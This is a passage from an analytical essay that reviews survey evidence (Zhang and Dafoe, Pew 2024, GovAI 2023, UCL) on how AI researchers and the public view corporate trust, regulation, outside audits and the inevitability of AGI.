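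The summary of this result omits a weakness that comes from the regression's reference group, a fourth group of institutions made up mainly of universities and non-profits. Regression coefficients for groups usually measure a difference from the reference group. If that is the case here, the table shows only that trust in companies is no more closely tied to support for AI than trust in the reference group is. Trust in both could still be tied to support, and the published table has no separate figure for the reference group with which to check. Zhang and Dafoe call this analysis exploratory because they had not planned it in advance.

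There are other reasons to doubt that the finding applies to researchers. Many Americans in 2018 had probably given little thought to who should manage AI, and unconsidered answers tend to hide real links between opinions. Researchers have firmer opinions, and the companies often employ or fund them. Those who work at one may well have chosen it because they like AI and trust the firm.

In the 2018 survey, respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering tended to be more supportive of developing AI, and they rated all 13 governance problems as less important than other respondents did. This suggests that people with technical training may more often combine enthusiasm for AI with a relaxed attitude to governing it, though it doesn't mean that these respondents wanted companies in charge.

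### What American AI experts thought in 2024

A more recent survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compares the views of 1,013 AI experts living in the United States with those of 5,410 American adults (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). Pew found the experts among authors and presenters at 21 conferences and surveyed them between August and October 2024.

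| Opinion | Experts | Public |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than to harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |
| More worried that regulation will not go far enough than that it will go too far | 56% | 58% |
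| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |

The 58% comes from *Communications of the ACM*, since the overview itself rounds it to "about six-in-ten".

Experts were more than three times as likely as the public to expect AI to be good for the country, but only four percentage points less likely to distrust companies. This suggests that optimism about AI does not usually bring confidence in companies, although the two groups may differ in many other ways. The experts' answers alone also support this. Of the experts, 76% expected to benefit from AI and 55% lacked confidence in companies to behave responsibly, so at least 31% did both. Therefore, at least four in ten of those who expected to benefit distrusted companies, and by the same arithmetic, at least four in ten worried more about weak regulation than about excessive regulation.

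Over half of the experts doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively. People can doubt the government's competence and still want it to do more, so this does not necessarily mean that the experts favored self-regulation. One university expert, talking about hearings in Congress, complained that "they don't understand it at all" but still thought regulation was very important. An expert at a private company thought companies had a great deal of responsibility, but doubted that this had much influence on what they chose to pursue and how fast they released it.

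Among experts at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those at private firms. A majority of experts at private firms therefore probably had at least a fair amount of confidence in their industry, the clearest sign in any of these surveys of a group that trusts companies with AI. The two groups had similar views of the government.

Oddly, the 2019 survey found nothing similar. Across its seven Western companies, industry researchers gave an average score of about 1.09 and academics about 1.20. Fewer than 40 industry researchers rated each company, so the small difference means little, but there is no sign of greater trust within industry. This may be because the 2019 survey named companies individually, so people at one firm were mostly rating its competitors, while the Pew question about "U.S. companies" let respondents think of their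 own employer. Attitudes may also have changed as AI became a much bigger business.

The Pew sample is not a cross-section of AI researchers. McClain and colleagues included conferences on business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, and they warn that the answers represent only the people who replied. Experts in ethics and policy may be more likely than engineers to want regulation, so a purely technical sample might have worried less about weak rules. The experts were also less decided than the totals suggest. In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, a chapter of the same report, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) found that 21% were unsure whether the government was more likely to go too far or not far enough in regulating AI.

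### Checks by outside specialists

People who work at the companies building AGI may trust their industry and still want somebody to inspect it. In 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, summarises the answers of the 51 who responded. Of these, 98% agreed that the companies should commission outside audits of powerful models before deploying them, and 98% also supported assessing the risks beforehand.

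On a scale from −2 to 2, company employees rated the 50 practices 1.54 on average, compared with 1.36 for people in civil society and 1.16 for academics. In this small group, the people closest to building AGI were the most willing to accept precautions and checks, which doesn't fit a version of the first explanation in which they want to be left alone.

But respondents were most enthusiastic about checks by other specialists. Schuett and colleagues list the statements in order of average agreement, and outside audits came third. Reporting accidents and near misses to the state and to other companies came tenth, registering large training runs with the state came 43rd, notifying the state before deploying a powerful model came 46th, and telling the people whom a model would harm came 47th. All of these still had more agreement than disagreement.

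The wording also leaves companies with much of the control. A company that "commissions" an audit chooses and pays the auditor, and someone can agree that companies *should* do this without wanting a law that requires it. Support for outside audits is therefore compatible with expert-led governance, if independent auditors count as experts.

The 98% is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. The organisers picked people for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, so nearly all of them had professional reasons to take these practices seriously. The organisers also used agree-disagree statements, and only 4.5% of all ratings were disagreements. The ranking of the practices is probably more informative than the level of support for any one of them, because a general tendency to agree would raise support for them all.

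### Scientists, companies and the belief that AGI is inevitable

Researchers seem to accept some parts of expert-led governance but not others. There is good evidence that they trust scientists, at least among machine-learning researchers in 2019. Trust in companies seems to be a majority view only among experts who work for them, and those experts are a minority of most samples, including UCL's.

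Keeping regulators out has the least support. More of Pew's experts feared weak regulation than any other outcome, and most respondents to the AAAI survey went further and wanted AGI to be publicly owned. There is less evidence about how much power researchers think the public should have, because Zhang, Pew and GovAI did not ask them. UCL's finding that researchers would rather involve the public late than early is still the best evidence that they want to keep some decisions to themselves.

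Zhang, Pew and GovAI didn't ask respondents whether AGI is inevitable, so their surveys can't show whether people who believe it is trust companies more than non-believers do. UCL's published results don't settle this either. GovAI's respondents from AI companies are perhaps the closest this evidence comes to a group of believers, since most worked for organisations that intend to build AGI. But people can work towards AGI without thinking it inevitable, and some join such a company because they think their choices will affect how AGI turns out.

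If someone does compare researchers' trust in companies with their expectations about AGI, differences in where the researchers were educated could easily skew the result. In the 2019 survey, respondents with a first degree from China gave Western technology companies an average trust score of 1.56, compared with 1.16 from those with a first degree from the United States. For Chinese companies, the averages were 1.29 and 0.46. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who studied in Asia also expected human-level machines sooner. People who expect AGI could therefore appear to trust companies more simply because both attitudes are more common among researchers educated in Asia.
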